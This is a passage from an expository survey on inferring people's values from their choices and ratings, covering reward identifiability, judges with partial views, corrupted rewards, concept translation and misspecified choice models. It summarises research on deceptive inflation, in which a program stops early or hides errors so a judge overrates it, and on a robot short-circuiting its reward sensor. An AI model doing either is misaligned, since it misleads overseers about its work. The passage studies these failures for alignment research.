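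People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the result suggests that people judging the clips consider how well the car will drive in future, and that a single video can change what they expect.

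If a judge's expectations change halfway through, a learner that fits one value function to all the comparisons will mix up two sets of expectations. Comparing clips that end in the same state avoids this problem, because whatever future the judge expects is the same for both clips and cancels out. But this works only if the clips don't change what the judge expects. A judge who sees the robot walk into the left wall and stay in cell 1 learns that the row doesn't wrap round. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to judges who learn from clips.

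The axiom also requires the judge to believe that the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Suppose a judge thinks the robot could fall into a pit and never get out. If one clip leaves the robot more likely to end up there, the difference lasts forever and outweighs anything in the clips, so no finite value function can represent it. The judge's choice between these clips reveals nothing about how much they liked what they saw. Again, the learner can avoid the problem by comparing clips with the same ending.

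Some violations of the axiom are harmless. A judge who ignores the future altogether violates it, but Marklund and Van Roy show that the theorem still applies if we add an imaginary state, with no value, to which everything leads.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

If a film shows which door the visitor opens but not what is behind it, the judge has to guess, and so rates opening the left door at *pu*. The learner again can't separate the value of cake from the belief that it is there.

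Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general model of this. A judge sees a record of what a program did, such as a log file, and considers every history that might have produced it. The judge's rating of the record is

Σ B(history | record) × G(history), summing over possible histories

where B is the probability that the judge gives to each history and G is the history's true value to them. A standard learner assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats this rating as the value of what really happened.

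In one of their examples, a program installs one software package and can then try to install another. The ordinary command records errors but is silent if it succeeds, so a silent record could also mean that the program never tried. A different command produces a long log that proves success but annoys the judge. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. Installing only the first package is worth 1, installing both is worth 6 (or 5 with the long log), and a failure brings the total to 0. This table compares the true value of each option with how it looks to two judges. The sceptical one thinks a silent record means success 10% of the time, and the trusting one thinks it does 90% of the time:

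| What the program does | True value | Sceptical judge's rating | Trusting judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first package | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Uses the ordinary command | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Produces the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The ordinary command is the best choice, but neither judge's ratings teach the program to use it. With the sceptical judge, the program learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the program does worse to stop the judge underestimating it. With the trusting judge, it learns to stop early and let the judge assume that it finished. They call this *deceptive inflation*, because the program gets a better rating by making the judge overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

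They prove that, if each history always produces the same record, these are the only two ways the ratings can mislead a program. A program that gets the highest possible ratings but isn't truly one of the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any of the best programs that gets lower ratings.

A learner that knows what the judge believes about hidden events can allow for those beliefs when it interprets the ratings, but it still can't always determine what the judge values. In a second example, a program can use a command that hides error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the program used the command, so the learner can infer only an average of the two cases' values from the ratings. If the judge thinks the cases are equally likely, a value of 11 for each fits the ratings as well as 1 without the command and 21 with it.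 A learner that chose the second pair of values would teach the program to hide errors.

In general, the learner can't detect a change to the rewards if, for every record, its effects on the values of histories average to zero under the judge's beliefs. The example with the long log has no such ambiguity, because rewards for individual states can't produce the only change in those values that would average to zero.

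Lang and colleagues simulated four cases. Learning that allowed for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while standard learning found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't fully determine the values. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the learner's model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which errors in a model of the dynamics cause errors in beliefs about hidden states, which distort the reward learned from comparisons.

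### When a model of the judge's beliefs is good enough

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that judges think in terms of features rather than assigning a probability to every possible history. Nobody can write down all those probabilities, and judges probably don't think that way. A judge who reviews computer code might notice whether it is valid, simple or open to attack. The rating is the sum of the values of these features, each weighted by how strongly the judge believes it is present.

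Suppose a judge rates a program at 3 because they think it is valid and secure, but they missed a security flaw in it. If the judge never notices a flaw in any program, the learner can't find out what they think of flaws, and might even conclude that they like them. If the judge does notice a flaw in another valid program and rates it at −4, the learner can work out that a flaw is worth −7 to them. If the learner also knows that the judge missed the flaw in the first program, it can correct that rating to −4.

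Lang and Forré call a model of the judge *complete* if the ratings, together with the model, determine the value of every possible history. A model is complete whenever the true features of every history are a weighted sum of the features that the judge believes are in the records they rate. So the judge can misread some records, as long as their beliefs about all the records cover enough combinations of features.

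The learner doesn't need the judge's exact list of features either. It can use a different model that *covers* the true one, meaning that whatever values the judge might have, the learner's model can represent both the ratings they would give and the true values of all histories. Lang and Forré prove that if such a model is also complete, any reward in it that fits the ratings gives the right value to every history.

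These two requirements conflict. A model with more features is more likely to cover the judge's way of thinking, but a model that covers it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more. Lang and Forré suggest, but don't test, taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that a simple linear formula can translate them into the judge's own features. The formula would have to work both for what really happened and for what the judge thinks happened.

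A model can fit the ratings well without covering the true model. Suppose the judge gives a 3 to a secure program and also to a program with a flaw the judge missed. A learner that assumes the judge noticed the flaw can fit both ratings perfectly by concluding that the judge doesn't mind flaws.

### Corrupted reward signals

A learner might try to avoid interpreting people's choices by receiving a reward signal directly, from a sensor or from a person who scores each situation, but that signal may be wrong. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward.

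They prove that if the true rewards and the errors in the signal can be anything, no policy can guarantee much, because every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sensor might be accurate in one world, while in another every true reward *x* is replaced by 1 − *x* and the sensor changes it back to *x*. The robot receives the same signals in both worlds, so, as with the earlier regret bound for human values, whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

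A robot can still do badly when it knows that only a few of its reward signals are false. Everitt and colleagues describe environments in which at most two states have false signals, the robot can go wherever it likes, and many states have high rewards. Even there, a robot that allows for false signals can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states, its worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step, when the most it could earn is 1. The robot learns about each state only from the signal in that state, so it has no other evidence to check the signal against.

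The remedy is to get information about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. Suppose the robot can hear reports about the shower's reward in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, and knows that reports are unreliable in at most one of these places. If the reports in the kitchen and the hall put the reward at 0 and the report in the shower puts it at 1, the robot can trust the majority.

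In general, suppose reports are unreliable in at most *q* places. The robot can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can get from any place to any other and, for each state, can receive reports either in a place it knows to be reliable or in more than 2*q* places. The reports could come from watching a person act, from stories about what people value, or from a person's occasional careful evaluations.

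A majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the robot is when it receives a report. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but not for a person with a false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the shower is good for the robot will say so wherever the robot is, so the reports will all agree. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

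## When people value things as they themselves describe them

A person may think the shower is good for the household robot when the learner knows it isn't, but both agree that there is a robot and a shower. Nearly all the formal results assume this kind of agreement. For example, the theorems on recovering an agent's believed dynamics from its choices start from a list of states that the learner and the agent share. But people value things like friendship, fairness and healthy forests, which are part of how they themselves describe the world, and the learner may describe it differently.

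Sometimes the difference is a false belief about shared states. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. On three simulated grids, a learner that inferred both her picture of the city and her tastes got her preference right, although she reached her favourite goal on only one grid. A learner that inferred only her tastes confidently inferred the wrong preference. The successful learner's task was easy because it only had to choose between two pictures of the city, and both used the same map. It couldn't have handled a person whose picture includes something the map can't represent.

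### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, calls this harder case the *pointers problem*. It concerns *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, restates and extends the argument in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. It runs roughly as follows:

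- People's values apply to latent variables in their own models of the world.
- People want these things to be really so, and not just to believe that they are.
- A person's model may be wrong, and some of its variables may correspond to nothing in the world.
- A learner therefore needs the person's model even to state their values, and a more accurate model may have no place for them.

Wentworth defends the first premise in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He argues that the world was made of quantum fields long before anyone's model of it included them, so human values can't apply to quantum fields.

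His example of a variable that matches nothing is the happiness of ghosts. Suppose someone leaves out tea some nights for their grandmother's ghost. They think the ghost is pleased 90% of the time when there is tea and 40% of the time when there isn't, and pleasing it is worth 2 to them. By the softmax rule, they leave out tea on 73% of nights.

These numbers are the same as the confident cake-lover's, but the learner can't count how often the ghost is pleased, as it could count how often there was cake behind each door. If its states include tea but no ghost, it can still fit the behaviour perfectly by concluding that the person values leaving out tea at 1, even though the right explanation isn't among its candidates. If the person then finds a letter in which their grandmother complains about tea, they will stop leaving it out, and the learner won't have predicted that.

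### If there are no ghosts

One could reply that nobody needs to please ghosts that don't exist. A program could add the ghost to its model, set the chance that it exists to zero, and correctly conclude that the tea makes no difference. Demski accepts that there is no problem if the person's beliefs already include how they would respond to learning the truth and the learner can infer this.

He then gives the ghosts a larger role by supposing that people explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. Someone who learned that there were no ghosts might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued if they'd never believed in ghosts. They might not trust their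 own first reaction, so predicting that reaction correctly wouldn't be enough for a learner to determine how to help them.

One reader of Demski's essay thought this case contrived because few of a person's values depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts, for example, will still protect their family. Another reader thought that even a trivial habit, such as lighting incense for ghosts, raises the problem. Since there are no ghosts, something else must explain the habit, perhaps conformity or a liking for incense, and some of these explanations look a little like values. The first reader is probably right about most people, but showing that the problem is rare doesn't solve it.

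Demski's other example, which doesn't depend on superstition, is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. A program might understand all these links and have no variable for depression, while the people it is meant to help want to be rid of depression but can't follow the detailed account. The program shouldn't aim to convince them that their depression is gone, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model, because that would make it less able to help.

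Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and proposes that the program should use models that the person believes keep track of what they care about. People can believe that someone else's judgement of depression is better than their own, as they might with an outstanding psychiatrist. They need to believe that the program's estimates track the truth, because a program that only had to agree with their estimates could succeed by fooling them.

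This test doesn't require the program to share the person's concepts, but the program must know which models the person would consider better, and the person may be a poor judge of that.

### Replacing one model with another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to carry out such a translation when an agent's goal refers to states in its model of the world and the agent then adopts a better model with different states. De Blanc rejects the alternative of defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings. The readings would carry over to the new model, but the agent could then meet its goal by tampering with whatever produces them.

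His method looks for two maps. The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and φ⁻¹ goes the other way, though it needn't be an exact inverse. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the old and new models. Let A₀ and A₁ contain the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The method chooses the maps that bring these approximations as close as possible:

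φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first line means that the agent can predict an action's effect in one model by translating to the other, predicting there and translating back. The second means that the agent expects the same sensor readings under both models. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best maps he found match the ends with the ends:

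| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the second place, the same maps would assign a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle. The 0.5 comes from the method, and nothing in the agent's original goal supports it. De Blanc calls his approach ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models.

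### When the features of a concept come apart

A concept can also fail while most of the model stays the same. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, give the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. A police robot with this definition would now arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who later recover. The paper calls this breakdown *model splintering*, and calls extending the concept to the new cases *concept extrapolation*. Armstrong says in another interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), that the cases lie on a continuum, from whether a repainted car is still a car to a complete change in how someone describes the world.

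This is also a problem of identifiability. A learner watching nineteenth-century doctors could have explained their efforts by a reward for keeping hearts beating or by a reward for keeping brains alive. Both would fit, because hearts and brains nearly always failed together. The same ambiguity arises with programs. In one video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters later moved it, agents ignored it and ran to the right.

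Franklin and colleagues recommend preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible, but they give no way to measure how much is preserved. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, still considers the ability to extend values to new situations vital for AI alignment. A scientist can drop a concept that no longer helps with prediction, but a program that protects people can't drop the concept of a person. Something in its new model has to replace that concept, and predictive success doesn't determine what the replacement should be.

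### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one person's latent variable must have a counterpart in another's model. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and each has a latent variable that explains everything the two sets have in common. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, whatever his model is, if and only if she can work out her variable from either set alone.

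Temperature comes close to meeting this condition. We can determine it from any small region of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one. Bob's model must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if he has no word for it. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, but many pairs of observations have no such variable.

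Even an exact translation can miss what someone values. Suppose the person with the ghost thinks that the stairs creak and the lamps flicker exactly when the ghost is displeased. The learner knows that a draught causes both, and the person and the learner agree about how often they happen. The ghost's mood then meets the condition, so "the ghost is displeased" translates exactly as "there is a draught". A program that acted on this translation would seal the windows and make the house warmer, but the person wanted their grandmother's approval.

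### Recovering hidden variables from data

A learner that starts from camera images has to find the latent variables itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone don't determine them. If two or more independent factors produce the images, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce the same images just as often, with each new factor mixing all the old ones. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They added that the task might still be possible with suitable assumptions about both the models and the data.

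Recent theorems supply such assumptions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a program that compresses each observation into a few numbers and learns to predict the next ones. If the hidden variables follow a normal distribution, the program recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. In July 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended this to worlds where someone acts. The hidden state *z* changes according to

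z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where *a* is the action and A and B are matrices. The learner sees only the actions and some scrambled version of *z* that loses no information. A program that predicts as well as possible then represents the state as *y* = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and predicts the next state as QAQᵀy + QBa. So it recovers the state and the dynamics, both turned by the same unknown Q.

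The theorem also requires that every hidden variable be predictable enough to stand out from nonlinear mixtures of the others, and that people's actions vary even when the state is the same. If people always act the same way in the same state, the learner can't separate the effects of their actions from what would have happened anyway. If their actions vary only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error in the learned dynamics can be 100 times as large for more varied actions as for the recorded ones.

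These results concern variables that really drive what the learner sees. They offer no way to recover a ghost, which drives nothing.

### What a rotation does to a reward

Suppose two hidden variables describe a forest, its health and its density, and a forester values only health. Thinning the trees would raise health by 1 and lower density by 2, so it is worth 1 to the forester. A learner has recovered both variables up to a rotation. If it takes its own first variable to be health, its estimate depends on the rotation:

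| Clockwise rotation | What the learner's first variable measures | Estimated value of thinning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health | 1 |
| 45° | (Health + density)/√2 | −0.71 |
| 90° | Density | −2 |
| 180° | Health with its sign reversed | −1 |

All four learners predict the forest equally well. The last would make it as unhealthy as possible.

The rotation does no harm if the reward is rotated along with the variables. If the forester's values are a weighted sum *w*·*z*, the weights Q*w* applied to the learner's variables give the same total for every forest. The learner can find these weights without knowing Q, for instance by asking the forester to rate three sufficiently different forests, which is enough to determine two weights and a constant. But the learner can't assume that the reward depends on only one of its variables, because a reward that depends on one of the forester's variables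 usually depends on both of the learner's.

A goal given as an example also still works after rotation, because rotation preserves distances. Zhang and colleagues' planner uses this when it looks for actions that bring the state close to an encoded picture of the goal. But a forester who shows the program a photograph of a healthy, dense forest doesn't mean that density matters as much as health. Klindt and colleagues' theory assumes that rotation leaves costs unchanged, which *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes as a "strong" assumption.

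### One more unknown, or no clear line?

The person's description of the world may be one more thing for the learner to infer, along with their values, beliefs and way of reasoning. The ghost example partly supports this, because the letter about tea changes what the person believes will please the ghost but not how much they want to please it. Within their own model, beliefs and values are as distinct as they were in the example of the two doors. A learner with the right variables could separate them by the same methods, and it could find out about the ghost by asking.

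Demski doubts that there is a sharp distinction between values and beliefs, and the case of the person who stops believing in ghosts supports his doubt. Mr Smith's money might have been worth less to him after his wife's death, but he and the theorist could still agree on what the outcomes were. When the person stops believing in ghosts, something they valued is no longer among the outcomes. If they go on being honest, they may have valued honesty all along, or they may have just decided to value it. There may have been no fact about how they ranked worlds without ghosts, and if so, no data could have revealed their ranking.

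Both views are right about some cases. When two models have variables that refer to the same things, as with cake, not knowing how a person describes those things is an ambiguity like the others, and more evidence can reduce it. But if something a person values has no counterpart in a better model, the question of what they would value if their beliefs were true has no answer until someone chooses a translation, and that choice is a normative assumption.

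The first kind of case is probably more common. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if people didn't already divide up the world in similar ways. The example of a healthy forest belongs partly to both kinds. Even if a program's description of every tree matches the foresters', that leaves open whether a forest that needs regular fires is healthy while it burns.

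## Acting on an incomplete or mistaken separation

A program often has to act before it has fully separated someone's values from their beliefs, and some of the assumptions it used to separate them may be wrong. How much these problems matter depends on the decision.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of how people choose is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They doubt any realistic model will be free of error, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions in cognitive science. For three standard models, including perfect maximisation and the softmax rule, they specify exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong.

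Some errors are harmless for most purposes. If a learner thinks a person's choices are twice as noisy as they are, it will infer under the softmax rule that everything matters to that person twice as much as it does. It will still rank the person's options correctly, so it can choose well for them. The error would matter if the learner had to give a cake to one of two people, because it would favour whoever chose more consistently.

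Other errors change what the person seems to want. Skalse and Abate cite research showing that a mistake about which options someone had can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, a learner may see a customer buy plain cake and not know that the chocolate cake had sold out. If this happens every afternoon, the learner will become more and more confident that the customer prefers plain.

### A misjudged discount factor or misjudged dynamics

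Readers of the serial put up with episode 10 to reach a strong episode 11. With a discount factor of 0.95, their reward for reading episode 10 is −0.65. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 calculates 2.20 − 0.5 × 3.00 = 0.70 and concludes that they enjoy the episode. The inferred reward changes by only 0.03 for each 0.01 of error in the discount factor, but its sign is wrong whenever the learner assumes a discount factor below about 0.73.

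Errors about the dynamics also have a proportionate effect, though the multiplier can be large. Suppose the learner knows the person's value function V, and its dynamics never differ from the person's beliefs by more than δ in the probability of any set of next states. The reward it infers for an action is then wrong by at most

γδ (max V − min V)

For someone who plans far ahead, the gap in value between the best and worst states can be huge. Suppose a student can take a revision class before a one-off exam, and passing would make every later month better by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, passing is worth 100. If the student thinks the class raises their chance of passing by three percentage points but the learner assumes two, the learner will overestimate how much the student enjoys the class by 0.99, which is about as large as a month's benefit from passing.

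### A tiny error that ruins the reward

An error in the predicted behaviour that is too small to notice can also ruin the inferred reward. Suppose someone walks to work over a footbridge, and running across the motorway instead would be worse for them by 20. Under the softmax rule, they would run across about once in 500 million trips. But once in 1,000 trips they are distracted and pick one of the two routes at random, so they end up on the motorway once in 2,000 trips.

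A learner that doesn't allow for distraction calculates that the motorway is worse by only log 1,999, or 7.6. A softmax model with the person's true values would have predicted their choices to within 0.05 percentage points. If a program using this estimate can offer a short cut worth 1 to them but with a 10% chance of leading onto the motorway, it will put the expected cost at 0.76 and recommend the short cut, although the real expected cost is 2.

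The problem arises because the learner works with logarithms of probabilities, which change quickly when the probability is near zero. If the person took each route about half the time, the same error of 0.05 percentage points would change the inferred difference in value by only 0.002. So the learner's estimates are most reliable for options that people choose fairly often, and least reliable for the disasters they almost always avoid.

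Adding distraction to the model helps, but the learner still can't recover the penalty of 20. If the learner knows the person picks at random once in 1,000 trips, any penalty much above 15 predicts almost the same behaviour, so the learner can conclude only that the motorway is very bad. That is enough to reject the short cut.

### Questions with the same answer under every reward

Economists often want to predict how people would behave under a new policy. They call such a prediction a *counterfactual*, and it is identified if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions for this when people's beliefs are accurate and the economist knows their discount factor and type of noise.

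Let R_a be the list of rewards for action *a* in every state, T_a the matrix of its transition probabilities, and *o* an anchor action. All the rewards that fit the behaviour satisfy

R_a = A_a R_o + b_a, where A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_o)⁻¹

The economist can calculate A_a from the dynamics and b_a from the choices, so only R_o is unknown. Now suppose a policy multiplies the rewards for each action by a matrix H_a, adds fixed amounts to them, and changes the dynamics so that A_a becomes A′_a. The new behaviour is identified exactly when, for every action,

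H_a A_a = A′_a H_o

The fixed amounts don't appear in this condition, so a policy that only adds a known sum to some rewards always has a predictable effect. If only the dynamics change, the condition becomes A_a = A′_a, which rarely holds. It fails, for example, for the cake-lover and the two door-lovers, who behaved identically until someone swapped the chances of cake.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the results with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it joins and a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Economists rarely have data on all three, so they usually set one to zero. The table compares the truth with two models that fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, and shows how often the firm enters when demand is low:

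| | Truth | Model with no scrap value | Model with no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Enters, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Enters, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Enters, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are actually the same, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. But the model with no scrap value has a negative entry cost, so the percentage subsidy becomes a small tax. In the model with no fixed cost, it becomes a payment of more than 11, and the model predicts that the firm will repeatedly enter and leave to collect it.

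The effect of removing an option is also predictable if the dynamics of the remaining options stay the same. The effects of some changes to the dynamics are predictable if the economist knows more about the rewards. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period, all three versions of the firm entered 87.0% of the time. The versions agreed because the firm's actions don't affect demand and the economist already knew how much the firm earned at each level of demand.

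They found the same contrast in data on American farmland. One version of their model assumed that, apart from the measured returns, leaving land without crops brings no cost or benefit. The other dropped this assumption and used farmland prices to measure the land's long-run value. The data rejected the assumption, but both versions predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops. When replanting became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax, they predicted changes in opposite directions. A researcher could safely have used the rejected version to answer the first question but not the second.

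A learner that can predict what people will do may still be unable to tell how much better off they will be. If all of someone's rewards double, the data identify their new behaviour but not their gain. If a policy instead adds known amounts to their rewards, the data identify both.

### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

A program that wants to help someone may only need to know which of two policies is better for them. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the program can compare the two by using the logarithm of the person's own policy as the reward. Every other reward that fits the person's behavior differs from this one by potential shaping, which changes the value of all policies by the same amount. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same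 under all of these rewards.

At the doors, this reward is −0.31 for going left and −1.31 for going right, so always going left is better by 1. This is correct for the cake-lover and both door-lovers. The program can therefore improve on the person's own choices by always going left, without knowing whether they like cake.

The result holds only if the program uses the discount factor and dynamics behind the person's choices. For the cake-hater who is wrong about where the cake is, the same calculation also favours the left door by 1, although the right door is better by 1. The calculation also fails for the cake-lover after the swap.

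Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to put confidence intervals around such comparisons when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the dynamics. Their approach covers some changes in behaviour, such as how users replan after a platform removes an option.

The theorem also limits the error that a wrong model of choice can cause. Suppose the logarithm of each choice probability is within ε of what the softmax rule would give for the person's real values. The value of any policy is then wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), and a comparison of two policies by at most twice that. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and probabilities accurate to within 1% of their size, the comparison is off by at most about 0.4. On the motorway, ε is 12.4, so the limit is too large to be useful.

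When a question has no single answer, the learner may still be able to find a range of possible answers. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, gives a general way to calculate such ranges. Suppose the learner at the doors assumes that opening the left door is, in itself, worth between 0 and 0.5 more to the person than opening the right. From the rewards that fit, it can predict that the person will go left between 27% and 50% of the time after the swap. The learner still doesn't know how much the person likes cake, but it knows that the right door is now at least as good for them as the left.

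### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that chooses whatever its own causal model of the world predicts will work best. The paper assumes the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and how well each result serves the agent's goal, but not the agent's model.

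In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who take another drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the past, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Among them, all those given treatment B did well, but only half of those given treatment A did.

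The observer wants to know how much better the AI thinks treatment B is for the new patients. The 40% contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the difference. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure changed, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit is

P_B(level, good) + P_A(level, bad) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

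where P_B(level, good) is the share of patients on treatment B who had the relevant blood pressure and did well, and P_A(level, bad) is the share on treatment A who had it and did badly.

The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models the AI might have, which make the same predictions about everything it has seen. In one, treatment B works for 80% of the new patients and treatment A for 20%, while in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%.

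The range gets narrower as the new situation becomes more like the old one. If 90% of past patients had naturally had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates, the difference would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and the AI would certainly choose treatment B. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range, whereas weaker assumptions widen it:

| What the observer assumes | How much better the AI may think treatment B is |
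|---|---|
| The AI is right about past effects, and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| When patients do well, the AI's own goal is met at least 90% of the time | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The cause of the change is unknown, but 90% of new patients have the relevant blood pressure | −0.55 to 1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, in an unknown way | −1 to 1 |

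In the last row, the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour about what the AI will do, because the AI's opinion could be anything. The same is true if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the results it measures.

These limits apply to an observer who has only behaviour and its results. Someone who knew more about how the treatments work, or could inspect the AI's model, might predict its choice exactly.

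### Keeping every explanation or choosing one

A program that can't tell which explanation is right has to choose between acting on the likeliest one and finding an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose someone has swapped the chances of cake behind the doors, and the program knows only that the person is the cake-lover or one of the two door-lovers. It can pick a door for them, toss a coin, or tell them about the swap and let them choose. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best door, on average:

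| What the program does | Cake-lover | Door-lover | Door-lover who dislikes cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Goes left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lets the person choose | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Letting the person choose is never the best option, but it is never bad if their beliefs are accurate. A softmax chooser with accurate beliefs makes few mistakes when the stakes are high and loses little from mistakes when the stakes are low. Between two doors, their average loss can't exceed about 0.28, whatever they value. But a cake-lover who doesn't believe the announcement and keeps going left 73% of the time loses an average of 0.73 per visit.

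Caution is a poor choice if the program has good evidence about what the person wants. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that the person is the cake-lover and a 5% chance that they are the ordinary door-lover. Going right then loses 0.05 per visit on average, compared with 0.27 for letting them choose. The 95% would have to come from something other than the person's past choices, such as how most people feel about cake, or how the person compares films in which a visitor finds cake with films in which the visitor doesn't.

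A program can also be too cautious to help. Suppose it also considers the mirror image of each possible person, who has the opposite values and usually picks the worse door. The program could now lose 3 by going left or right. It could lose 2.86 on average by letting the person choose, because the mirror image of the door-lover who dislikes cake would go left 95% of the time when the right door was better by 3. Tossing a coin would lose at most 1.5 on average, half the largest possible loss, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound. A program that minimizes its worst-case average loss would therefore toss the coin, ignoring everything it knows about the person.

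If the program allowed every combination of planner and reward, it would have no reason to favour any action, including doing nothing or asking for instructions. To be useful, it has to rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour, though perhaps not many. In the door example, assuming that people usually pick the option that is better for them excludes the mirror images. Letting the person choose then has the smallest worst-case loss of the four options, and the program doesn't have to decide whether they like cake.
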